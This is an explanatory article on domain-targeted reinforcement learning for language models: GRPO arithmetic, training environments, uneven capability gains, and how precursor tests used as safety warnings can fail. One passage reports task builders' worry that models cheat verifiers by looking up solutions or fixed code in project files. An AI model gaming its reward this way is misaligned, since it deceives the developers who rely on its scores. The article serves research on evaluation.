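# Domain-targeted reinforcement learning and abilities that arrive out of order

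## What it means for an ability to arrive out of order

Domain-targeted reinforcement learning trains an AI language model on many tasks from one field, such as mathematics or programming, and adjusts the model according to how its attempts score. Since 2024 it has become one of the main ways AI developers improve their models. The improvements have been large in subjects where a computer can check the answer and often smaller elsewhere. People usually expect both machines and students to learn easy skills before hard ones. Training aimed at one field might upset that order, so that a model meets a demanding standard before it improves at the easier skills related to it.

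### From predicting text to practising tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of writing. They do this by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is called the base model. It can already do a fair amount, because the writing includes worked solutions and program code. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wrote that its base model's training text held so much mathematics and code that the model could produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

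In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and whatever decides whether it succeeded is called the verifier. In an older version, developers collected human judgements about which of two answers was better, trained a second model to imitate those judgements, and used it as the scorer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces that second model with a check, such as an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests that a computer program has to pass. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how one family of open models was trained. Its verifier gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists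 the advantages as less subjectivity and no cost for gathering preferences.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave another reason: fixed rules are hard to cheat. But Barber and Denain, writing later for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks, and cheating was the worry that came up most consistently. For instance, a model might look up the solution or find the repaired version of a program in the project's own files.

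A training environment consists of a simulated setting, tools and graded tasks. For a mathematics question, it can be just the question and its answer key. For office work, it may be a working imitation of a spreadsheet program, with a task such as building a table of revenue by region and a verifier that compares the result with a reference copy.

### One coding task from start to finish

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, print one of their tasks in full. The task starts from a bug report on DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had built a dataset of ten rows and deleted one, but the library still gave its size as ten.

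The prompt contains that report and a description of the available tools. The environment is a copy of the library from before the bug was fixed, with a command line. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and one command, receives the output, and writes the next command. It can search files, edit lines and run scripts until it issues a command that submits the work. The verifier then runs a short test that builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the library now counts nine rows. The project's own fix added one line, but any change that passes the test earns the reward.

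For each problem, the model produces ten rollouts. Each earns a reward of one if it passes and zero if it fails, with a deduction if it runs too long. Suppose three of the ten pass. The software compares each reward with the group's average, then makes the text of those three rollouts slightly more probable and the text of the other seven slightly less so. It adjusts every word in a rollout alike, whether or not that word affected the outcome. If all ten earn the same reward, none differs from the average, and the software discards the group.

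Golubev and colleagues ran this loop over 7,249 tasks, starting with an open model that fixed 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. First training the model on its own successful attempts raised that to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%.

### From o1 to long tasks with tools

Barber and Denain date the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI announced in September 2024 after training it on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model. The percentages are for one attempt per question.

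| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 808 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics questions | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology questions | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

MMLU scores changed least, though a model that starts at 88% has little room to improve. Physics and biology are easier to compare because GPT-4o scored near 60% in both. o1 gained 33 points in physics and fewer than 8 in biology, although the biology score is noisy because that part of the test is small. Human raters preferred an early version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks. OpenAI also trained o1 further on programming, which raised its contest rating to 1,807. The announcement gives no scores for that version outside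 programming, so it doesn't show how the extra training affected other abilities.

DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. An experimental version of the model, R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first training on human-written solutions. It generated 16 rollouts per question, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training was limited to what a verifier could check. The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, but the company left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. The finished model, R1, could not use a search engine or a calculator. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, and remarked that an environment for tool use would not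 be hard to build.

Other groups were already building training environments. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues presented what they called the first environment for training software engineering agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. It had 2,438 tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described tens of thousands of bug-fixing environments, along with 1,827 synthetic environments for other work. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the coding model Qwen3-Coder trained across 20,000 environments in parallel. Its developers' later *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes creating more environments by planting bugs in existing code and generating a matching bug report for each.

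The tasks have grown longer too. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes how research on coding models moved from writing single functions to repairing existing projects, and then to generating whole projects. Barber and Denain describe office work as a major growth area now. Models have been slower to improve at using a computer through its screen, and the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* offers a reason. A developer can easily check whether an online order went through, but can't send a thousand copies of a model through the same shop's checkout. Running a thousand copies of a code project costs very little. On this argument, a domain needs cheap repetition as well as a verifier before training can push it ahead. The essay also lists other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

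### Thresholds and the skills that come before them

A threshold is a level of performance in one domain at which a developer or evaluator says a model's risk or use changes. A precursor skill is an easier skill that people expect to appear before a harder one, so they test for it as a warning. Some precursors are component skills, which the harder skill requires. Others are companion skills, which usually improve along with the harder skill but are not necessary for it.

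If the threshold is driving alone across a busy city, braking in time is a component. Parallel parking is a companion, because learners pick it up in the same lessons, and an examiner can reasonably guess from how well someone parks how well they drive. The guess would be wrong for a learner who drives well but whose instructor always parked the car. Reading a map also seemed to be a component until satellite navigation made it unnecessary.

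Before training, the bug-fixing model often reasoned correctly about the next step but then typed the command in the wrong format, or typed several at once, so the surrounding software could not carry anything out. Golubev and colleagues name this as the main reason for the low initial score. Issuing a well-formed command is a component of fixing bugs in their set-up, but not in SWE-RL, an earlier system they mention, where the model writes the whole repair in one pass and has no commands to format. Whether a skill is a component therefore depends on how the task is done. An example of a companion is the ability to edit an existing program in several languages, which people who do well in programming contests generally have but the contests do not require.

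Abilities that arrive out of order can undermine the easy tests used as warnings of dangerous abilities. Testing directly whether a model could help to build a biological weapon is slow, expensive and possibly hazardous. Evaluators therefore test an easier skill that should come first and treat a low score as reassurance, and some company safety policies rely on the same approach. If the easier skill is a component of the harder one, a low score is good evidence that the model lacks the harder skill. If it is only a companion, a low score is reassuring only while training keeps improving the two skills together. A developer who buys or builds tasks for the harder skill alone may unintentionally break that link, and the model could then pass the danger threshold while still scoring low on the warning test.

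### Three claims of rising strength

Whether domain-targeted training can really produce this situation comes down to three claims:

1. One domain rises faster than the rest.
2. A model passes a threshold while companion skills stay low.
3. A model passes a threshold while a component skill, tested alone, still fails.

Confirming claim 1 for a training run requires scores from before and after the run, in the targeted domain and several others, with some allowance for how much room each test left for improvement. A much larger rise in one domain than in the others is called a capability spike. If the other domains rose about as much, the claim fails for that run, and the improvement in the domains that weren't targeted is called transfer.

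There is evidence on both sides. In the smallest model of *Tulu 3*, RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following raised the score on a test of school arithmetic problems from 84.3% to 87.6%, while MMLU slipped from 68.7% to 68.2%. These changes are small, but they fit the report's warning that a higher average across all tests "is not guaranteed". Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes far more training, with reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 code tasks, after which scores also rose in mathematics, general reasoning and other work with tools. These are the developer's own measurements, but claim 1 has to hold up against results like them. Targeting can also make a model's abilities more even. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek collected failures that its employees had run into and rebuilt them as environments, so that training focused on the model's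 weaknesses.

Claim 2 requires a threshold fixed beforehand, a model that passes it, and companion scores still near those of models that raised no concern. It would be refuted if companion skills had always risen by the time a model crossed the threshold. R1-Zero comes close to illustrating the claim. Guo and colleagues report that it did better than about 80% of human contestants on Codeforces, yet scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages, and 46.6% on a test of following exact instructions. But nobody had set the 80th percentile as a threshold, and R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, which could lower its score on an editing test without showing much about its editing skill. The gap also closed after later stages of training, some of which used software engineering data, and the finished R1 scored 53.3% on Aider-Polyglot.

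Claim 3 is consistent with the definition of a component as something the task cannot do without, because the claim is about components tested alone. A model might use a skill during a task but fail a test that presents the same skill in an unfamiliar form. A tool might supply the skill, as satellite navigation does for the driver. Or the model might do the task without the skill, in which case the evaluators mistook a skill that usually accompanies the task for a component of it. To confirm the claim, evaluators would need to find a model that passes the threshold but keeps failing the component test under several wordings and with the same tools available. The claim is wrong if better prompting removes the failure or if components always arrive first.

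The bug-fixing model is some evidence against claim 3, since bad formatting lowered its whole score. The preparatory stage that nearly doubled that score also gave practice on successful repairs, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain. Still, a lower score is what we should expect when a necessary step often fails. If a task has twenty necessary steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it completes all twenty only about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes no retries, but Golubev and colleagues' environment returned an error after a malformed command and let the model try again. Even with its formatting trouble, the untrained model fixed one bug in nine. A component that fails often is therefore weak evidence for claim 3 unless the evaluator also reports how often it fails and how many retries the harder task allows.

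## What the training rule predicts about uneven progress

The bug-fixing model learned from comparisons among its own attempts at the same bug. R1 learned in much the same way, through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it gives fairly definite predictions about which abilities should improve and in what order.

### One GRPO update

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a small mathematics model. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should turn out. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of several attempts instead. An update has four steps:

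1. The model writes a group of answers to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, four times as many as R1-Zero.
2. A verifier scores each answer. *DeepSeekMath* still used a trained scorer here, which R1 replaced with fixed rules for reasoning tasks.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
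4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

In the earlier case of three successes in ten attempts, the average is 0.3, so a success is 0.7 above it and a failure is 0.3 below. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.5 and −0.65. If only one of the ten attempts succeeds, its advantage is +3 and each failure gets about −0.33, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

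Many versions also limit how far one round of training can move a probability. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calculates that under the usual 20% limit, a word with a 1% chance of appearing can rise only to about 1.2% in a round, while a word at 90% has no effective limit. A successful but unusual move may therefore take many rounds to become common. Developers can loosen this limit. *DAPO* raised it to 28%, and the first reinforcement learning stage for the finished R1 allowed an elevenfold rise.

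### Tasks that teach nothing

As in the bug-fixing loop, a group whose answers all pass or all fail teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero.

For pass/fail rewards, the spread depends only on the pass rate, p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p, while a failure lies p below the average and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p as how often the model gets a success it can learn from, and 1 − p as how much room it has left to improve.

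In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove under some simplifying assumptions that the expected improvement from one update has an upper limit proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's pass rate. This limit is highest when the pass rate is one half, but a task with that pass rate may still teach little. The result doesn't apply to standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the dependence on p(1 − p). Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to replicate R1-Zero worked better without the division. A group with identical scores contributes nothing with or without it.

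Choosing tasks by this rule seems to help. When Foster and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on the questions with the highest p(1 − p), it scored 21.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.1% under ordinary sampling. A separate GRPO run gained less, from 35.5% to 37.1%. *DAPO* replaced all-pass and all-fail groups with fresh ones, and its AIME score rose from 42% to 50%. This was the last of several changes made in turn, so the size of the gain may depend on the earlier ones.

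A model can learn from a hard task only if at least one attempt in the group succeeds. For a task with pass rate p, the chance of that in k attempts is pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 64 attempts, this chance is about 6% at a pass rate of 0.1% and about 73% at a pass rate of 2%. A developer would need about 1,300 attempts per group to reach 73% on the 0.1% task. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from people who build and use training tasks, several of whom wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

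The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same pass rate. This is reasonable for repeated attempts by one model at one question, but it can be badly wrong for an average over many questions. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a model always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. The average pass rate of one half looks ideal, but the model learns nothing because every attempt in a group gets the same result. Similarly, a 2% average could come from a few questions that the model always solves among many that it never does. Then 2% of groups would contain only successes and the rest only failures. An average pass rate therefore can't show by itself whether training can improve the model.

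### Why scores on long tasks can jump

Many of the tasks developers now train models on take dozens of steps. If a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time, the model completes the task in about 4% of its attempts (0.90³⁰). At 98% per step, it completes about 55%. A modest eight-point gain on a test of single steps would therefore correspond to a thirteenfold rise in the end-to-end score.

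| Reliability per step | Completes all 30 steps | At least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 21% | nearly 100% |
| 0.98 | 55% | nearly 100% |

The last column shows that the task becomes trainable well before the model is good at it. At 80% per step, most groups contain no success, but at 90% nearly every group contains one. Even then, an evaluator seeing a 4% completion rate might reasonably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

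These figures assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, a model may get every step right or every step wrong depending on whether it understood the request. If failures always cluster this way, 90% reliability per step gives 90% completion. If failures are instead spread across as many attempts as possible, completion could be zero. At 98% per step, completion could range from 40% to 98%. Step scores alone therefore don't determine how often a model will finish the whole task.

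Retries also raise the completion rate. If the model notices a failed step and gets one more try with the same odds, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes 74% of tasks. A model that learned to notice its mistakes could improve suddenly without getting any better at its first tries.

Some jumps have simpler causes. R1-Zero's scores rose abruptly after about 8,200 training steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to DeepSeek having doubled the maximum length of an answer.

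### Footholds and ladders

A model that never succeeds at a hard task can still learn it through easier ones. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, work out mathematically when this should happen. They study a small network that must follow a list of L instructions. Each instruction changes one state into another, and the network earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The network can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly, but training has to teach it which one to apply next.

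In this theory, success on the whole list is roughly Δᴸ, where Δ is the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated state. The learning signal is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). For a long list, Δᴸ stays close to zero until each step is fairly reliable, so learning is slow at first. Once the steps are nearly perfect, 1 − Δ approaches zero and learning slows again.

If the network practises only on lists beyond a certain length, its accuracy barely rises above chance. If it practises on a mixture of lengths, the short lists raise Δ until longer ones become learnable. When each length is only a few times the previous one, the network steadily learns longer lists. When the gaps are large, the theory predicts a long plateau and then a rapid rise. During the plateau, scores stay near 100% on short lists and near zero on long ones, although the network is still improving in ways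 these scores don't show.

Huang and colleagues then tried real language models on multiplication. A model with 1.5 billion weights passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it trained only on five-digit numbers. A stronger model with 4 billion weights learned from four, five or six digits alone, so whether a task is out of reach or easy to train can depend on the base model. When the lengths in the training set were closely spaced, the models mastered longer numbers one after another. When the gaps were wide, accuracy on the hardest length stayed at zero to the end, so the runs showed the predicted plateau for that length but not the later jump.

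This kind of ladder is narrow because its problems differ only in their number of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems in real subjects may also require rarer basic skills than easy ones do, which their theory can't cover. In practice, though, developers want a similar range of difficulty. One person told Barber and Denain that a good set might mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. A developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

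Some methods can also help a model learn a hard task without a full series of easier ones. The bug-fixing model trained on its own successful repairs before reinforcement learning. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a network that gets feedback on every step can learn lists that are far too long for it to learn from final results alone. They also cite methods that start a model partway through a known solution, which leaves it fewer steps to get right. If a developer used such methods, an evaluator who expected scores to rise on a series of easier tasks first would get less warning.

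### Skills inside and outside the domain

The rule also predicts which skills should improve within a task. In the 30-step task with 90% reliability per step, every successful attempt gets the twelfth step right, but so do about 90% of the failed ones. Correct versions of that step are only slightly more common among the successes, so training makes them only slightly more probable. The same happens at the other 29 steps. The score on each step rises slowly, while the completion rate rises much faster.

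Component skills inside the domain should therefore tend to improve first. A long task produces almost no successes until its necessary steps are fairly reliable, and training then strengthens those steps further. If a component was already reliable in the base model, its score may hardly change, but it would at least be high. The prediction is weaker for components tested alone, because GRPO rewards a step as it occurs in the task, with the same tools and format, and a separate exam question about that step would still require some transfer.

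The rule does not push companion skills in the same way. If a habit appears equally often in successes and failures, the rule raises and lowers its probability by equal amounts on average, even if the habit would be very useful in another task. A skill that never appears in the rollouts gets no direct push, but it can still improve because many skills share the same weights, and an adjustment for one may help another.

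*DeepSeekMath* shows some of this indirect improvement. Its reinforcement learning used questions from only two sets of mathematics problems, yet scores rose on all the other tests, including Chinese-language ones. But these also tested mathematics, so the skills were closely related. R1-Zero trained on a wider range of checkable reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek still described its performance in writing and open-domain question answering as limited. On this reasoning, companion skills should often improve with the target if they are close to it, but may not if they are distant.

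### What makes a domain trainable

If GRPO needs scored groups of attempts, models should improve faster in domains where those groups are easy to produce. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy's general term is verifiability, which he says requires an environment that is resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score them.

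Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, likewise expects "a jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks whose results are easy to verify. In a later post that Willison also quotes, Karpathy says coding models have improved rapidly partly because their rewards are verifiable. He contrasts a paid coding agent that can restructure an entire code base in an hour with a free voice assistant that gets simple questions wrong. But Willison notes that the voice assistant appears to run on a much older model, so the contrast isn't good evidence about the effect of rewards.

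In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts more weight on how easily a task can be repeated. He calls this "grindability", and it also requires a simulator that behaves identically each time. Karpathy's conditions already cover most of this, but Patel adds that it matters so much because models need vastly more examples than people do.

The pass@k formula shows how much repeated attempts help. A model with a 2% pass rate on a task has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. With only five attempts, it would need a pass rate of about 23% for the same chance. If attempts in a domain take too much time or money to repeat often, training therefore requires a much better starting model, even with a perfect verifier.

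Patel's examples are winning a court case, building a business and helping a candidate win an election. All have clear outcomes, but these may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with one decision changed. He expects this obstacle to shrink in computer use once coding models can build faithful copies of common applications. If so, progress in coding would make computer use easier to train, and the order in which abilities arrive would depend partly on which simulators developers can build.

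### Formal models of uneven competence

Two theoretical papers treat unevenness more generally, though neither measures a real AI system. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) places all possible tasks along a line, and the model has the correct answer only at points scattered randomly on it. Between those points, the correct answer varies unpredictably, and the model makes the best possible estimate from the nearest point on each side. Its expected error is largest in the middle of a wide gap.

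Gans proves that users run into wide gaps more often than an average over gaps suggests. He compares the known points to the supports of a bridge. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. This makes the bridge safer everywhere but just as uneven, because the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones.

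Gans's paper is about whether people should rely on an uneven tool. His model spreads new knowledge at random along a line, whereas targeted training concentrates it. One could adapt the model by adding all the new points in one stretch of the line. Errors would then fall in that stretch and stay the same elsewhere, but only because Gans assumes that an answer depends solely on its two nearest known points. That assumption rules out distant transfer, so the model can't be evidence against it.

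In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) model training by assuming that each update has a limited amount of force to divide among abilities. They measure each ability's share by how far the update moves it. Their main theorem is that unequal shares over a training run lead to unequal gains. This is nearly true by definition, and the proof has a gap. One ability could receive twice as much force as another, but at a stage when force has half the effect, and both would gain the same amount. The theorem holds if the effect of a given amount of force stays constant.

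Shu and Wei describe transfer between two abilities as a coupling, which is positive when the same change to the weights improves both and negative when it improves one and harms the other. Training on a narrow target should then produce the most uneven results when its couplings to other abilities are weak or negative. They list testable predictions, such as that early concentration of updates should predict later unevenness, but report no experiments.

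### The case for general problem-solving

According to Patel, AI companies are betting on a different outcome. They expect models to acquire general skills by practising millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments. One such skill is making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with these general skills could learn what it needed about an unfamiliar domain while working on it, so that domain would not need its own verifier or simulator.

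GRPO gives some reason to take this seriously. A trick that works in only one spreadsheet program earns reward only in tasks that use that program. Checking one's work or recovering from an error can help in almost every environment, so updates across these environments would reinforce the same habits. In Shu and Wei's terms, varied training would favour abilities with positive couplings to many others. R1-Zero developed habits of this kind, such as reconsidering an earlier step, although DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and a required format.

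How far this goes depends on how much of the difficulty is shared across domains. Persistence won't supply a missing fact about chemistry, but it might help a model find that fact with a search tool. Task builders seem to consider some kinds of practice more general than others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other capabilities, while a researcher wanted tasks that draw on common skills.

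Patel calls the question open but is doubtful. He points to a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models may get worse when they work with longer contexts than they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

If the bet is right, companion skills should improve along with the targeted ones as training becomes more varied, and a model would be less likely to cross a threshold while its companion skills were still weak. The clearest test would be in domains for which nobody has built a training environment, since GRPO does not directly train skills in those domains.

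## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

GRPO can only reinforce successes that the model already produces, so reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable and never add new ones. If so, an evaluator could find out what a model might be able to do after training by letting its base model try each task many times. Researchers have tested this idea since 2025, either by comparing trained models with their base models over many attempts or by inventing small tasks for which they control all of the model's training data.

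### Base models that catch up

The main evidence for doubting that reinforcement learning adds new abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by GRPO on mathematics. The trained models did better on all six sets of test problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

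In a separate run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, at least with current methods. They suggest that better exploration or tasks with many rounds of interaction might change this. A model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 did beat its base model at large numbers of attempts, so the measure can detect added abilities.

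The conclusion assumes that a correct answer reflects correct reasoning. A program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of the six clear cases on AIME. These samples are small, but luck doesn't seem to explain the result.

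Whether a model has an ability also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, with enough attempts even random text would contain a solution. Someone who can check answers easily may get nearly as much from a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts as from one that succeeds half the time, but someone who gets only one attempt won't. Reinforcement learning could therefore move a model past a threshold that requires reliable success on the first attempt, even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right.

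An average can also hide new abilities if the model loses others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks only the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including on a held-out test, but others stopped being solvable as training continued. The paper attributes the falling total to overtraining. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses among problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can reinforce a wrong approach before the model samples the rare correct one.

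Newly solvable problems don't necessarily require new skills, though. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the new solutions to existing skills becoming more reliable over long chains of reasoning. As in the earlier 30-step example, a modest gain at each step can let the trained model solve a problem that the base model almost never solves. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the sceptical view, finding that training changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

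### Longer training

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs stop too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues made this argument in *ProRL* (2025), which describes unusually long reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues report in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that this longer training extended what the model could solve in an area where the base model was weak, two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

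Training for more steps doesn't always help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reports that simply extending one run sharply lowered its programming-contest score, while other runs stalled. The researchers restored progress by resetting the optimiser and the reference copy of the model, which is used to keep training from moving the model too far. Sun and colleagues say that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell why a new strategy appeared. Invented tasks make this easier because their solutions can't already be in the pretraining text.

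### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. In the first stage of training, a Llama model with 8 billion weights learned what each function does. In the second, they trained it on either single functions or nested pairs, in which one function acts on the output of another. They then tested it on combinations of functions it had learned in the first stage but not used in the second.

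| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If combining functions required only getting each one right, it should have solved about 73% of the three-function problems (0.9³). It solved almost none, so in this case greater accuracy on single functions can't explain the gain from practising pairs. The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, but only if the model had already learned Countdown's basic skills.

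Other experiments give conflicting evidence about what a model needs before it can learn to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues suspect they failed because the training lacked combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, a model that practised combined problems of three to five parts improved only if it had earlier imitated some two-part examples. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' work.

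In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. A model can carry out every part reliably and still learn nothing from combined problems if it never produces a complete solution. A little instruction in combining the parts can help it succeed for the first time. Yuan and colleagues' pairs were probably short enough for the model to get some right unaided, while the longer chains in *Select and Improve* were not.

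The effect also appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing training questions so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. After training on two-question chains, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy on three-question chains, compared with 40% after training on the original questions. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

The order in which a model learns combinations can depend on how the parts are arranged as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models mastered Countdown solutions that divided the work evenly before they mastered deep, lopsided ones. Some lopsided solutions remained unreliable even when compared with others of the same depth. An evaluator who ranked tasks by their number of steps could therefore predict the wrong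 order.

### Replacing several steps with one

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a task in which a model reduces a string of letters to a single target letter by applying rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They trained a small model from scratch on single rules and then rewarded it only for reaching the target in the correct format. They could check every step because they had written all the rules.

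The model could write only 256 tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. On the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

At first, training mostly strengthened the model's use of single rules. After about 5,000 updates, the model increasingly merged several rules into one valid step, which its earlier training had never included. By about 12,500 updates, these merged steps outnumbered single-rule steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a language model with 4 billion weights to simplify logic circuits.

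The length limit makes this result less striking, since the base model might have solved more problems with more room to write. Reinforcement learning added a shorter method. This suggests how claim 3 could come true, because a model that always merges two steps no longer has to write either one separately. But the model's use of single rules improved first, and the experiment doesn't show that it lost that ability.

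### Sudden success after a long plateau

Sun and colleagues began with tasks that their model never solved. Their test suite, DELTA, includes a programming language that they invented for puzzles from an old computer game. In one group of puzzles, the model must write a program that accepts a robot only if its coloured tape contains a certain sequence. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures suggest an average pass rate below about one in 4,000, though not necessarily zero.

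Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Performance improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When they switched back to rewarding only complete success, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. It then rose sharply, and the finished model solved every test puzzle.

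Each step used 768 attempts, so the plateau contained about 346,000. Even a pass rate of 0.1% would have produced about 350 successes to learn from. Someone watching only the share of fully correct programs would have had almost no warning. The partial-credit score rose earlier, but its plateau could have been mistaken for the end of progress.

Practising first on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only for some kinds of practice puzzle. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, while practice on treating colours as binary numbers did not, even though the two kinds of practice puzzle were about equally difficult. On a harder group of puzzles, even partial credit never led to a complete success.

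DELTA also complicates the argument that models need practice on combined problems. After training on separate bouncing-ball simulations, the model solved 60–70% of problems in some new combinations, such as a moving container with gravity. It had solved almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this easier because a program can include both pieces. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

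### What pretraining has to supply

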